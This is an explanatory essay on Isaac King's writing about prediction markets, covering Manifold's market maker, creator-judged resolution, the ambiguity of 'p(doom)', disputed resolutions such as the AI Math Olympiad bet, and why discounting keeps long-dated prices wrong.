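# Isaac King on how prediction markets should be designed and resolved

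## Who Isaac King is and what he has written about prediction markets

Isaac King is a blogger and a heavy user of Manifold, a prediction-market site that opened to the public in early 2022. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price of a share can be read as a probability. Any Manifold user can post a question, and traders bet with mana, a play money that they can't convert to cash. King has run markets there, built search and trading tools for the site and compiled its first FAQ. His profile on the funding site Manifund calls him the "proud holder of first place" on Manifold's inverse profit leaderboard, which ranks users by how much they have lost.

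Much of his published writing on prediction markets is about cases where a market's price is a poor guide to the event people think it is about.

### One share, from purchase to payout

Manifold's FAQ uses the question "Will Democrats win the 2024 US presidential election?" If the market stands at 50%, a YES share costs half a mana (M0.50). It pays M1 if the Democrats win and nothing if they lose. Someone who puts the true chance at 60% expects M0.60 back per share, a profit of M0.10.

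More generally, a trader who believes the probability is p and faces a price of q expects to make p − q on each YES share. A NO share costs 1 − q, and the expected profit on it is q − p. People who think the price too low buy YES and push it up, people who think it too high buy NO and push it down, and the price settles where nobody with mana to spare sees a profit worth taking. (A trader can think a price wrong and still have a better use for the mana. A good deal hangs on this for questions about the distant future.)

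A trade on Manifold doesn't require another person on the other side. Manifold fills each trade first against limit orders, which are standing offers from other users at a chosen price, and then against an automated market maker, a formula that always provides a price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the market maker used for yes/no questions since March 2022 holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares and keeps y^w × n^(1−w) constant, where the weight w comes from the probability the question's author chose at the start.

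If w = ½ and the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, the price is 50%. Suppose a trader spends M50 on YES. The market maker turns the M50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares (a pair is always worth M1, since exactly one will pay) and adds them to the pool, which then holds 150 of each. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two numbers in the pool is back at 10,000. That takes 83.3 shares, so the trader has paid about M0.60 each, and the price rises to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind, the same M50 would have bought 97.6 shares at about M0.51 each, and the price would have risen only to 52%.

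A subsidy is money added to a market to enlarge its pool, so that traders can earn more by correcting the price. Anyone can provide one on Manifold. The provider should expect a loss, because less mana comes back the further the price moves afterwards.

How reliable the resulting number is depends a lot on how many people have traded. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of the site's past markets, found that thinly traded markets did only mildly better than the base rate. Accuracy improved as trading volume rose from M100 to M10,000, with most of the gain in the first M1,000, but did not improve above M10,000.

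### The creator as judge

A market's resolution is the decision about how its question came out. On Manifold, the creator, meaning the user who wrote the question, normally makes this decision. Manifold's founders saw this as the point of the site. Manifold argued in its launch post that existing prediction markets allowed only questions with objective resolution criteria (the written rules for what counts as each outcome), which limited them to narrow questions that were easier to resolve. If creators could use their own judgement, "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" would be a legitimate market. The founders also believed that putting one person in charge would simplify resolution even for objective questions.

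They conceded in the post that "there are so many ways for this mechanism to go wrong": the creator might decide dishonestly, or traders might disagree with the decision and have no recourse.

Readers of the launch post argued over whether reputation would prevent this. One thought that if a creator resolved a 90% market the wrong way to profit through a second account, people would notice and avoid that creator's markets. Another replied that reputation only works where outsiders can check the answer, and nobody can check whether a stranger enjoyed a trip to Miami. Manifold agreed that personal questions are harder to audit, but said they draw less trading, so there is less to steal. A third reader proposed running further markets on whether a given creator would judge correctly, which some users had already started doing.

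In its early days, Manifold did not intervene at all. Its *Community FAQ* (2022) said that "Nothing" would happen if a creator resolved a market incorrectly or never resolved it, and advised users to avoid the markets of people they did not trust. Creators could also bet in their own markets, restrained only by other users' disapproval.

Manifold has since retreated from this position. Creators still resolve their own markets, but moderators will overturn a resolution in exceptional circumstances. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* tells creators not to exploit loopholes in their own questions and to clarify criteria that prove too vague. But once people hold shares, a clarification can move mana from one side to the other, just as a resolution can.

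According to Manifold's early documentation, any creator could also resolve a market N/A, which cancels the market and reverses its trades. Now only moderators and staff can, and Manifold warns creators in its FAQ not to count on it when they write a question. Suppose a trader buys 100 YES shares at M0.40 each and sells them at M0.70, for a profit of M30. If the market later resolves N/A, Manifold takes the M30 back, which can leave the account negative if the trader has already spent it. People who still hold shares get back what they paid, but nothing for the months in which they could have bet that mana on something else.

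### The FAQ, the blog and the trading tools

In his funding proposal, Manifund's *Isaac's Blog Writing*, King says that he wrote the original Manifold FAQ in early 2022 and earned one of the site's first bounties for it. Manifold's documentation at first linked to the FAQ on King's blog. On 22 June, *Updating docs (#549)* (Manifold, 2022) replaced that link with one to a copy on Manifold's own site. The September 2022 text credits King as the original compiler but also invites readers to edit it, so no single sentence, including "Nothing", can safely be attributed to him.

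King's blog, Outside the Asylum, is mostly about the card game Magic: The Gathering. He told Manifund that he had published over 60 articles in four years and that the blog had become one of the main information hubs for the program that trains and organises Magic's judges. He also said that Google had counted 26,000 visitors in the past year, though he suspected the real number was lower. On 1 April 2022 he published a joke article about replacing Magic's judges with prediction markets.

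King also built a search page and trading dashboard for people who found Manifold's own search too limited. Moderators used one of the tool's features to sort markets into topics in bulk. He planned to let traders enter only their own probability for an event, and the software would then calculate the stake using the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets according to the bettor's edge.

In the winter of 2023–24, King applied for money to write about prediction markets more seriously from a $30,000 prize fund that Manifold had set up for work by its users. The fund used impact certificates, which let people proposing projects sell investors a share of any future prize. Each month, Manifold judged how much finished work had been worth to the company, and it paid nothing for ideas that had not been carried out.

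King's proposal listed four articles already in progress. The most ambitious investigated how much people can learn from markets such as "will AI wipe out humanity", given their distorted incentives. The others were a guide to avoiding scams when trading cards online, a retrospective on Whales vs. Minnows (a market he ran in 2023, whose traders decided the outcome), and a piece on misconceptions about "assassination markets". None of the four was among the posts he later reported to Manifund, which were "Prediction markets are not polls", a calculator for long-term bets, "Understanding Subjective Probabilities" and a post on subsidies.

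Here is the written record in order, with his LessWrong posts included and the points and comments they had in late January 2026:

| Date | Piece | Where | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Original Manifold FAQ | Blog, later Manifold's site | A bounty from Manifold |
| 9 November 2023 | Prisoner's dilemma tournament (link post) | LessWrong | 64 points, 19 comments |
| By 15 December 2023 | "Prediction markets are not polls" | Blog | Valued at $400 by Austin Chen |
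| By 15 December 2023 | Long-term bet calculator | Blog | Valued at $50 by Chen |
| 10 December 2023 | "Understanding Subjective Probabilities" | Blog and LessWrong | 31 points, 16 comments; valued at $200 by Chen |
| 1 January 2024 | "Stop talking about p(doom)" | LessWrong | 42 points, 22 comments |
| By 15 January 2024 | Post on subsidies | Blog | A further $150 from Chen |

Chen is one of Manifold's founders, and his valuations come from the assessments Manifold published during the fund. He liked "Prediction markets are not polls" best and expected to send people to it for years. By the final round, he was seeing it cited in more and more places, including Calibration City, a site that compares the accuracy of forecasting platforms.

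His one complaint about its argument was that it left out bet size. In a poll, a person with a hunch and a person with inside knowledge each count once, whereas in a market the first can stake M5 and the second M500. Manifold's launch post had argued for markets over polls on different grounds. Mana is scarce, so people who bet well gain more of it and have more influence next time, while people who bet badly lose influence. Both arguments assume that the people with the most mana to stake also know the most about the question, which won't be true in every market.

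Another evaluator was less keen than Chen, calling the blog very high quality but judging its traffic low and its value to Manifold modest. King reported that when he showed the probability post to Magic players who knew nothing about forecasting, most were uninterested, though a few found it a good explanation. The median valuation of the whole project was $400 in December and $500 at the end.

### His remarks on other people's projects

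King was also an evaluator in the January 2024 round, and the short notes he wrote there include some of his most direct statements about market design. He gave $2,000, one of his highest valuations, to Mirrorbot, a program that copies questions from other forecasting sites to Manifold. He wrote that high-quality questions were "a necessity for Manifold" and that other platforms had already done the work of writing them. This view conflicts slightly with the founders' hope that anyone would write the questions.

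He was much less enthusiastic about "Fire the CEO" markets, which he valued at $20. In these conditional markets, traders forecast how a company will do if its chief executive leaves and if the executive stays, and the board is supposed to use the gap between the two prices to decide whether to act. King objected that the gap mixes up correlation and causation, because he thought a falling share price was more likely to get a chief executive fired than a firing was to bring the share price down. If he is right, a low price in the "fired" market may reflect only that boards fire people at companies already in trouble, and a board that took it as advice would keep executives it should dismiss.

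One of Manifold's own evaluators had made much the same objection a month before King did. Chen still thought the markets were promising because they might be a fun introduction to prediction markets, but that does not answer the objection.

### The LessWrong posts

Outside Manifold, King's writing has found most of its audience on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. As of 26 January 2026, the 20 most recent posts on King's account run from May 2022 to May 2025, and none is devoted to market design. The most popular by a wide margin, with 173 points, is about whether the journalist Christopher Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding. Others deal with computer security, units of measurement and orbital mechanics.

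A few of King's posts cover related topics but not prediction markets themselves. In May 2023 he asked how two people could negotiate a sale more efficiently, and in September he offered a "good enough" solution for two-party negotiations. Also in September, he argued that rational agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. That post earned only 17 points but drew 68 comments, more than any other on the list.

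The November 2023 tournament grew out of the same interest. Manifold hosted it, and entry was free. Contestants submitted programs of at most 240 characters that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. King later opened a second round, which had received one entry when he reported on it to Manifund, and he concluded that there was not much demand for tournaments.

Two of King's LessWrong posts bear directly on how to ask and answer a forecasting question. "Understanding Subjective Probabilities" explains what it means to assign a probability to an event that can happen at most once. "Stop talking about p(doom)", published three weeks later, objects that people in AI circles were quoting each other their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity without having agreed on which event they meant.

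## Stating a question precisely: probabilities and "p(doom)"

King wrote *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* for people who hear "I think this is 20% likely" and answer that the speaker just made the number up. He replies that a probability describes what the speaker knows. A coin flipped the same way every time will land the same way every time, so he sees no "50%" in the coin itself. Someone who puts heads at 50% means they know too little about the flip to favour either side. If they have just watched a very consistent machine flip ten heads in a row, they should put heads above 50%, though the coin hasn't changed.

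If that is right, a guess can be informative without a formal model behind it. King compares it to judging the temperature of a room. He can't tell whether his room is at 21, 22 or 23 degrees, but he is very sure it isn't at 15. Similarly, he doesn't know whether airport security has a 25% or a 35% chance of inspecting his suitcase, but he knows it isn't 1%. He also thinks people who reject numerical estimates often rely on one anyway, arguing that nobody can know a risk is 20% and then acting as though it were 0%.

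Words like "unlikely" are easier to use, but they can hide large disagreements. King quotes *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, on a UN climate panel's statement that a catastrophic release of methane is "very unlikely". The panel uses that phrase for any probability from 1% to 10%, so the statement is less reassuring than it sounds.

King recommends that people who have reached several estimates by independent methods take the geometric mean of the odds. For example, estimates of 10% and 50% are odds of 1:9 and 1:1. Their geometric mean is 1:3, or 25%.

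### The coin under the cup

People who worry about sounding too sure often give a range, such as "20% to 50%". King offers two readings that make sense of this, even though a single probability already expresses uncertainty. The speaker may be estimating their own error, and mean that they are 95% confident an ideal reasoner with the same information would give a probability between 20% and 50%. Or they may be describing how far new evidence could move their estimate. Someone at 50% might say "30% to 70%" because they can easily imagine learning something that would move them to either end.

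To illustrate the second reading, King imagines that someone has hidden a coin under a cup. You don't know which face is up, so your probability of heads is 50%, as it would be for a coin about to be flipped. The person who hid the coin then offers you 2:1 odds on heads, so you win $2 if it is heads and lose $1 if it is tails. At 50%, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. King says you should probably refuse, because the offer is evidence that the coin is tails.

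How strongly it suggests this depends on who makes such offers. Suppose 100 people each hide a coin and 20 of them peek. The ten who see tails all offer you the bet, and the ten who see heads don't. Eight of the 80 who didn't look also offer it, and four of their coins show heads. If you accept all 18 offers, you win four, or 22%. You need to win one in three to break even, so you lose about 33 cents per bet on average, even though 80 of the 100 people never looked at their coin.

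In a footnote, King uses the hidden coin to explain why prediction-market traders often leave a wide gap between the prices at which they will buy YES and NO. A trader who thinks an event is 50% likely might leave standing offers to buy YES when the price is 49% and NO when it is 51%. Both offers look slightly profitable, but the people most eager to accept them will be those who know something the trader doesn't. The trader will therefore tend to collect YES shares just before bad news and NO shares just before good news. Setting the offers at 40% and 60% leaves a margin for these losses.

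The argument fits limit orders best, because another person decides whether to accept them. Manifold's automated market maker trades with anyone, so its accepting a trade gives no information. Traders there have to infer the warning from the price, which earlier traders were content to leave unchanged. The gap also means that a price of 45% needn't be anyone's estimate, since a trader with offers at 40% and 60% has no reason to move it.

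### What 50% means

King described frequentism as the view that a coin has an intrinsic quality of being 50% likely to land heads, and LessWrong commenters objected. One pointed out that frequentists define probability by how often an outcome occurs over a long run of repeated trials. Another thought King's description sounded like the propensity interpretation, which treats probability as a tendency of the object itself. King agreed that he had mixed the two up.

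Another commenter objected that nobody knows whether the universe is deterministic, and that objective probabilities could exist alongside subjective ones. King had partly anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that a deterministic world is at least conceivable and that people in it would still need a theory of probability. This shows that subjective probability is useful, but not that it is the only kind. The commenter has the stronger argument, though King's practical advice doesn't depend on who is right.

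The longest exchange was about whether "50%" means that you can't distinguish between the outcomes. A commenter proposed rolling a die and recording tails if it shows a six, and otherwise flipping a biased coin that lands heads three times in five. The chance of heads is 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2, yet anyone who works this out knows a good deal about the process, and the two outcomes come about in different ways. King replied that you still can't tell which outcome you'll get, and that whatever else you know is irrelevant. He conceded that this was "somewhat tautological", because he was defining irrelevant information as information that doesn't change the probability, and he wasn't sure how to resolve it.

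The commenter was right. You have to do the multiplication before you can know that the remaining information is irrelevant, so you can't get the 50% from the definition, or the 40% either. A standard alternative defines probability through betting. You think an event is 40% likely if M0.40 is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a share that pays M1 if the event happens. This definition easily handles the die and the coin, and it is also the natural way to read a market price. But King's hidden coin shows that it works only if the person on the other side of the bet knows no more than you do.

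### Many questions under one name

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King lists four things people might mean by the term:

- AI kills us within 5 to 10 years.
- AI kills us within 80 to 200 years.
- If someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), we die shortly afterwards.
- If someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, we die shortly afterwards.

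He says there are about ten more. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means by "p(doom)" the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future.

Suppose two people both think that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and that, if it arrives, it has a 50% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. One of them reports the conditional probability, 50%. The other multiplies the two and reports 10%. Their answers differ even though they agree about both the timing and the danger. Two people who both say 10% may also disagree, if one expects AGI soon and thinks it fairly safe while the other expects it much later and thinks it very likely to kill everyone.

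The rest of the post is about persuasion, and King calls it "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. He thinks p(doom) has become a sign of group membership. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, some quote a high figure to show that they belong, and opponents dismiss the whole group as "doomers". He also thinks most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching them to an already strange claim makes people reject both.

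With people who understand probability, King recommends defining exactly which class of future events you mean. With anyone else, he recommends saying "It's risky", and getting them used to numbers on uncontroversial subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

This is slightly at odds with the earlier post, where he warned that vague words hide the difference between 1% and 10%. One commenter objected that if you tell people AI is risky, they will reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and that you can't answer this without probabilities. King replied that the other person would then have been the one to bring up probability. That is a reasonable debating tactic, but it only postpones the need to define the event.

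### The replies, and later attacks on the term

Several readers extended King's list. One imagined Alice, who gives a p(doom) of 90%, and Bob, who gives 5%. Both think AI will very probably take control away from humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob doesn't, so she wrongly concludes that he thinks losing control is unlikely.

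Another reader asked where risks other than AI fit in. King called this a "great point". He had focused on AI because most people he knew were talking about it, but he agreed that someone might report a high p(doom) because of bioterrorism and leave listeners thinking that person was afraid of AI. A third reader gave some toy numbers: a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable catastrophe, a 15% chance that it prevents one, and a 50% chance that humans cause one with or without AI. It is unclear which single number that person should report, and the numbers can't simply be added because the categories overlap.

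A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, raised a problem missing from King's list. People usually give their p(doom) without specifying what anyone does about the risk. The probability might be much lower under effective global regulation than with no response, and leaving this out makes the number look fixed. This may be the most serious ambiguity for anyone hoping to use a forecast to choose a policy.

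A more sceptical LessWrong reader argued that such estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten, so any figure means "somewhere between 0% and 100%". Someone replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Multiplying by ten gives 10:9, or about 53%, and dividing by ten gives 1:90, or about 1%. That range is wide, but it excludes both 0.1% and 90%.

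A 2026 LessWrong post repeats King's complaint about ambiguity, with the example of people who expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but put p(doom) near zero because a few thousand would survive. It also objects, as King hadn't, that averaging people's estimates counts the same evidence twice if they have already adjusted them towards estimates they heard from others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, also dislikes the term. He suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Critics replied that this is unclear too, because it leaves open whose policy it would be and how low the remaining risk must be to count as "prevented".

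The best defence of asking for p(doom) came from a podcast host who asks guests for theirs. More than a third of them either reject the question or give answers far outside the range of 10% to 90%, and the host finds that their views on policy often follow from their response. So even a vague number may separate people who think the danger is negligible from people who think it is overwhelming. But Alice and Bob agreed about everything even though their answers were 85 percentage points apart, so the host would still need to ask what each guest meant.

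### When the price includes the judge

Somebody has to define the event in a prediction market, because somebody eventually has to decide who gets paid. A separate dispute, over whether written criteria are enough, began on LessWrong in 2022 with a complaint about a Manifold market.

On Petrov Day each year, LessWrong commemorates the avoidance of a nuclear war. In 2022, some users could press a red button that took down the site's front page, and traders in a prediction market bet on what percentage of the day would pass before somebody pressed it. The page went down within a few hours, and anyone who bet the price down to 10% seemed certain to profit. Then the administrators restored the page, because a bug had let an unauthorised user press the button. The market's creator decided that this press didn't count, and the price climbed to about 30%. The creator eventually resolved the market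 N/A.

The complaint was that traders in an ambiguous market are betting on the judge. If serious money went into a Manifold question about whether Russia would use chemical weapons, a hedge fund choosing between 5% and 10% would want to know how sympathetic the creator had been to Russia or Ukraine. In symbols, with E for the event:

P(YES) = P(E) × P(judge says YES, given E) + P(not E) × P(judge says YES, given not E)

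Suppose the event has a 5% chance of happening, and the judge would recognise it 70% of the time if it happened and wrongly declare it 5% of the time if it didn't. The fair price is 0.035 + 0.0475, or about 8%, and more than half of that comes from the judge's mistakes. That share grows as the event gets rarer, which is a problem for questions about catastrophe.

Manifold staff who replied accepted much of this. Other readers pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site where moderators review each question before publication. Its questions are more precise, but they take longer to write and understand, and many people wouldn't bother to ask them.

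Stricter wording can also make a question differ from what people wanted to know. Kalshi, a regulated real-money exchange, ran a market on whether the US government would forgive student debt. Its rules carefully defined broad debt relief, but also required that it come by law or executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and traders who had correctly predicted the relief lost their money. One reader suggested that creators write the question and the method of resolving it separately, and say which takes precedence if they conflict. This wouldn't prevent every dispute, but traders would at least know which of the two would decide the outcome.

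More recent cases suggest that bigger exchanges have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, an early 2026 survey of disputed resolutions, describes a dispute on the exchange Polymarket, where traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The criteria left too much to judgement, because he wore jackets that some news organisations called suits and others didn't. The exchange Kalshi followed its criteria when it resolved a market on the audience for the Oscars from the first figures in the *New York Times*, and it kept to that decision even though the newspaper published higher figures within a day.

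LessWrong users disagree about how common such problems are. In a later thread, one put the share of contentious Polymarket markets below 5%, and another thought it was nearer 0.3% to 1%. The problems may be much more common in questions about AI. One commenter guessed that 33% of those on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift the commenter's own probability by more than ten points. The commenter's example was that many questions about AI test scores don't specify whether the AI may search the web, or make many attempts and submit its most common answer.

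None of this is King's argument. King's ten latest LessWrong comments as of October 2025 contain nothing about resolution criteria or ambiguous outcomes. The closest is one that objects to a statistic about honey farming because its source had excluded shrimp and other marine animals.

### Gold at the Math Olympiad

Even careful forecasters can leave gaps in a question. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Austin Chen turned the bet into a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

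The two men had described different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which would include an AI finished in November that could solve July's problems. In early 2025, traders on Manifold argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, and one bought M10,000 of NO during the argument. Christiano then commented that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

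Yudkowsky told traders on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out who had won, and that he hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use. Chen said he would resolve the market YES if they still disagreed. A trader who was sure Christiano would be strict therefore had to estimate how generous Yudkowsky would be.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Three former medallists had graded its proofs for the company. Google followed with a gold-level result that the Olympiad's coordinators had graded. According to a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong discussion of the results, the market had been at about 40% beforehand. It jumped to 93%, though the person who reported the jump thought OpenAI's result might not yet meet the bet's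 terms. Christiano wrote on Manifold that the two deadlines had caused most of the confusion, and that he hoped the market would use the stricter one.

Manifold had opened a sweepstakes version of the market alongside the play-money one, but it decided that the criteria weren't good enough and cancelled that version (resolved it N/A) on 9 December 2024, seven months before the contest. The play-money version appears to have resolved YES. A LessWrong user who bet on YES later reported a profit of M106 and a place in the market's list of top traders, which Manifold normally shows after a market pays out.

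Other markets on the same contest went the other way:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July, because the winning models were internal ones and no public model had come close in an independent test.
- Polymarket's version relied on two outside prize competitions to declare a winner. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the trading, shows YES shares selling for a tenth of a cent.

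Someone who saw only the Polymarket price would have concluded that AI had failed.

Even if the question had been worded perfectly, the medal wouldn't have been a good measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With different problems, the same models might have missed gold.

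### Rewriting "p(doom)"

King recommends naming the exact class of events but doesn't supply a finished question. Here is one way to write it, purely as an illustration:

> Suppose that before 1 January 2036 an AI system can do the work of a typical professional in every desk-based occupation. Within five years of the day a system first qualifies, will AI be the main cause of death for at least 10% of the people alive on that day? The creator names three judges when the market opens, and they decide by majority when a system first qualifies and whether AI was the main cause. If no system qualifies in time, the market resolves N/A.

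Alice and Bob could now compare their probabilities, because the question clearly excludes loss of control without mass death, which would need its own market. The threshold is 10% so that someone is likely to survive to judge the outcome. But a person who cares mainly about extinction may feel that this is no longer their question, as happened with the student-debt market. The judges would also have to decide what "main cause" means if terrorists used AI to design a virus. Even a trader who was happy with the wording might not bet, because their mana could be tied up until 2041.

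## Why prices on distant events can stay wrong

In late 2023, King explained why traders avoid questions that are slow to resolve. He did so in comments on *Extreme probabilities project*, a funding proposal on Manifund by Evan Daniel, who had been using prediction markets for over 20 years. Daniel asked for money to make prices near 0% and 100% more accurate. He thought it was very difficult to get a price beyond about 95%, however certain the event. An EA Forum post gives an extreme example, in which Manifold users were trading a market called "This market will resolve no" at 5%.

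Errors of this size matter most for catastrophes such as nuclear war, where a 5% chance warrants a very different response from a 0.05% chance. King called himself "a big fan of this goal" and offered $750 if Daniel fully achieved it, but he expected the project to fail.

### What a correct bet earns

Suppose a market on something that can't happen has a year to go, and YES trades at 10%. A NO share costs M0.90 and is certain to pay M1, a return of 11%. King put the average growth of mana on Manifold at about 4% a month, and at that rate M0.90 invested elsewhere would grow to M1.44 by the end of the year. A trader who knows the price is wrong would therefore give up M0.44 per share by correcting it.

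More generally, let p be the trader's probability for the event, m the YES price, r the monthly return available elsewhere and T the number of months to resolution. A NO share costs 1 − m and pays 1 − p on average, so it is worth buying only if

(1 − p)/(1 − m) ≥ (1 + r)^T

King didn't write this formula, but it follows from his argument. If p = 0, the YES price can be as high as 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T without anyone gaining by correcting it. The table gives that limit for King's rate of 4% a month and for 4% a year, which is closer to what real money earns in a savings account.

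| Time to resolution | Limit at 4% a month | Limit at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 37.5% | 3.8% |
| 5 years | 90% | 17.8% |

These figures assume that the trader's money stays locked up until the end, with no loans and no early sale. Selling early doesn't raise the monthly return if the price follows the 4%-a-month limit down as the deadline approaches. A NO share then costs M0.62 with a year to go and sells for M0.79 six months later, which is still a return of 4% a month. The trader does better only if other people correct the price sooner.

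The same reasoning applies to YES shares, which are worth buying only if p/m is at least (1 + r)^T. With a year to go and 4% a month available elsewhere, someone who thinks an event is 50% likely has no reason to trade at any price between 31% and 69%. Someone who thinks it is 3% likely has no reason to trade between 2% and 39%. Both ranges are about 37 points wide, but 3% is close to the bottom of its range, so the price can be much too high but only slightly too low. Discounting therefore pushes prices towards the middle, and the bias is worst at the extremes.

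Real-money traders face a milder version of the problem. Pat Myron, a LessWrong commenter, gives the example of a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, which traded at around 3%. Correcting the price would have earned more than $30,000, but at a lower rate of return than a risk-free investment. Such a price is also easy to hold up, because at 1% nobody can earn more than 1.01% on NO, while anyone who thinks the true chance is 2% expects to double their money on YES.

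King objected to subsidies for the same reason. A bigger pool might let the trader in the first example stake M9,000 instead of M90 at close to M0.90 a share, but their return still couldn't exceed 11%. King wrote that subsidies reduce the cost of trading towards zero, but that even at zero it is "still irrational to bet" when a higher return is available elsewhere. He thought this was almost always true of markets below 3% with more than a month to run.

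### Daniel's bundles

Daniel wanted to group high-confidence markets and create another market on how many of them would resolve as expected. Bots would trade between the group market and the individual ones to keep their prices consistent. King dismissed both the bots and the group markets as "further epicycles".

Traders can have more reason to correct the prices of unlikely events when one market combines several of them. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening, and YES trades at 5% on all of them. A NO share in any one market costs M0.95 and pays M0.98 on average. That 3.2% return beats 4% a month only if the market resolves within about 24 days. Suppose another market asks whether none of the ten will happen. The individual prices imply a YES price of 0.95^10, or 60%, while the true probability is 0.98^10, or 82%. Buying YES at 60% has an expected return of 36%,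 which beats 4% a month even if the market takes almost eight months to resolve.

King's objection would apply to the bots, however. If traders push the group price up to 80%, a bot can buy NO in all ten markets and bet against "none" in the group market. This costs 10 × M0.95 + M0.20 = M9.70 and pays M10 unless two or more of the events happen, a return of 3%. So the group price would probably improve, but the ten individual prices would stay wrong unless the markets were about to resolve. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also thought bundling could be valuable without a solution to discounting.

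Daniel's rough budget for the project came to at least $2,900, about half of it for bounties to programmers, but the project received no bids. In December, four of the six evaluators valued it at nothing. In January all eight did, including King, who called the problem "extremely important" but said he could see no progress. Since nobody built the bots, the project's failure is little evidence of whether King's argument was right. Daniel had called the argument "entirely fair" and had never expected to fix prices beyond 99%.

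### King's partial retreat

After this exchange King built his long-term bet calculator, which converts the profit on a bet into an equivalent monthly interest rate. For the impossible event priced at 10% with a year to go, the rate is 0.9% a month. King repeated that no subsidy could make a market paying less than 4% a month worth betting in, but he said he stood corrected "on the whole" because he had found "a lot of existing markets" that paid more than 4% and that traders had neglected anyway. He thought bots and subsidies might help with some markets priced between 1% and 10% and resolving in one month to five years.

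That range is wider than his figures support. Even if the event is impossible, buying NO when YES is at 10% beats 4% a month only in markets that resolve within about 12 weeks. When YES is at 1%, buying NO does so only in the last eight days. With more time left, the trade makes sense only if the buyer can get a loan, sell quickly or earn only a lower return elsewhere.

The retreat still matters, because if people ignore bets that pay more than 4% a month, something other than the discount rate is keeping them away. They may not know that the market exists, or they may not want to spend half an hour researching a question to make M5. A subsidy can raise the profit from M5 to M50, and a bot can save them the half hour. King later wrote a separate post about subsidies, and told Manifund that Manifold had promised him some mana for it.

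The 4% figure is also an average, and returns vary among traders. A Substack essay, *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, says the richest users leave a huge amount of mana unused, partly because they can't find enough good bets. These users may earn close to zero elsewhere, so they could profitably correct almost any price. King's number looks about right for busy traders. One user who commented on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) had a net worth of about M121,000 and had been making around M4,000 a month, or 3.3%.

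### Where subsidies work

Others are more hopeful about subsidies. A LessWrong essay argues that a large enough subsidy can make up for many drawbacks, including slow resolution, because traders will put up with inconvenience if someone is openly giving money away. It suggests, among other things, that the sponsor always offer to trade on both sides, for instance buying up to $1,000 of YES at 48% and selling up to $1,000 at 53%.

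King's objection is much weaker at those prices. A trader who thinks YES is 80% likely and pays 53 cents expects a return of 51%, which is worth waiting ten months for even at 4% a month. A sponsor can attract that trader just by being willing to trade in large amounts. The essay also concedes that nothing will make a question about the next 20 years resolve quickly. It relies on traders being able to sell early, for example by buying at 50% and selling at 75% a year later, and subsidies do make that easier.

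One reader suggested denominating long bets in US government bonds so that the stakes would earn interest. Another replied that this would still be expensive for anyone who could earn more elsewhere, and proposed shares in a stock index fund. But if the bet is on a catastrophe that would also crash the stock market, YES holders would be paid in shares that had just lost much of their value, so they would pay less for YES than their probability implies. Daniel thought betting in stock index funds was correct but solved only part of the problem.

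*Why prediction markets aren't popular*, published in Works in Progress, argues that liquid markets on a wide range of important topics need subsidies, and that these would be expensive.

### Changing the payout, or lending the stake

King thought a real solution would have to change the market's structure to make the return competitive. The two best suggestions he had seen were larger loans and "some sort of log payout market structure", which he credited to the economist Robin Hanson.

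He gave no details of the first. In Hanson's best-known design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from q₁ to q₂ earns b × ln(q₂/q₁), where b sets the size of the subsidy. Someone who lowers the price of an impossible event from 5% to 1% earns b × ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041b. If the event did happen, they would lose b × ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61b. They normally have to deposit that amount in advance, so their return is 2.6% whatever the size of b. If this is the design King meant, his own objection applies to it unless traders can deposit less than they might lose, which amounts to a loan.

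Manifold already had loans. Each day it lends traders a small percentage of the part of their stake that it hasn't yet lent them, and they repay the loans when the market resolves. A commenter on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalled that the daily percentage had fallen from 4% to 1.5% and then to 1%.

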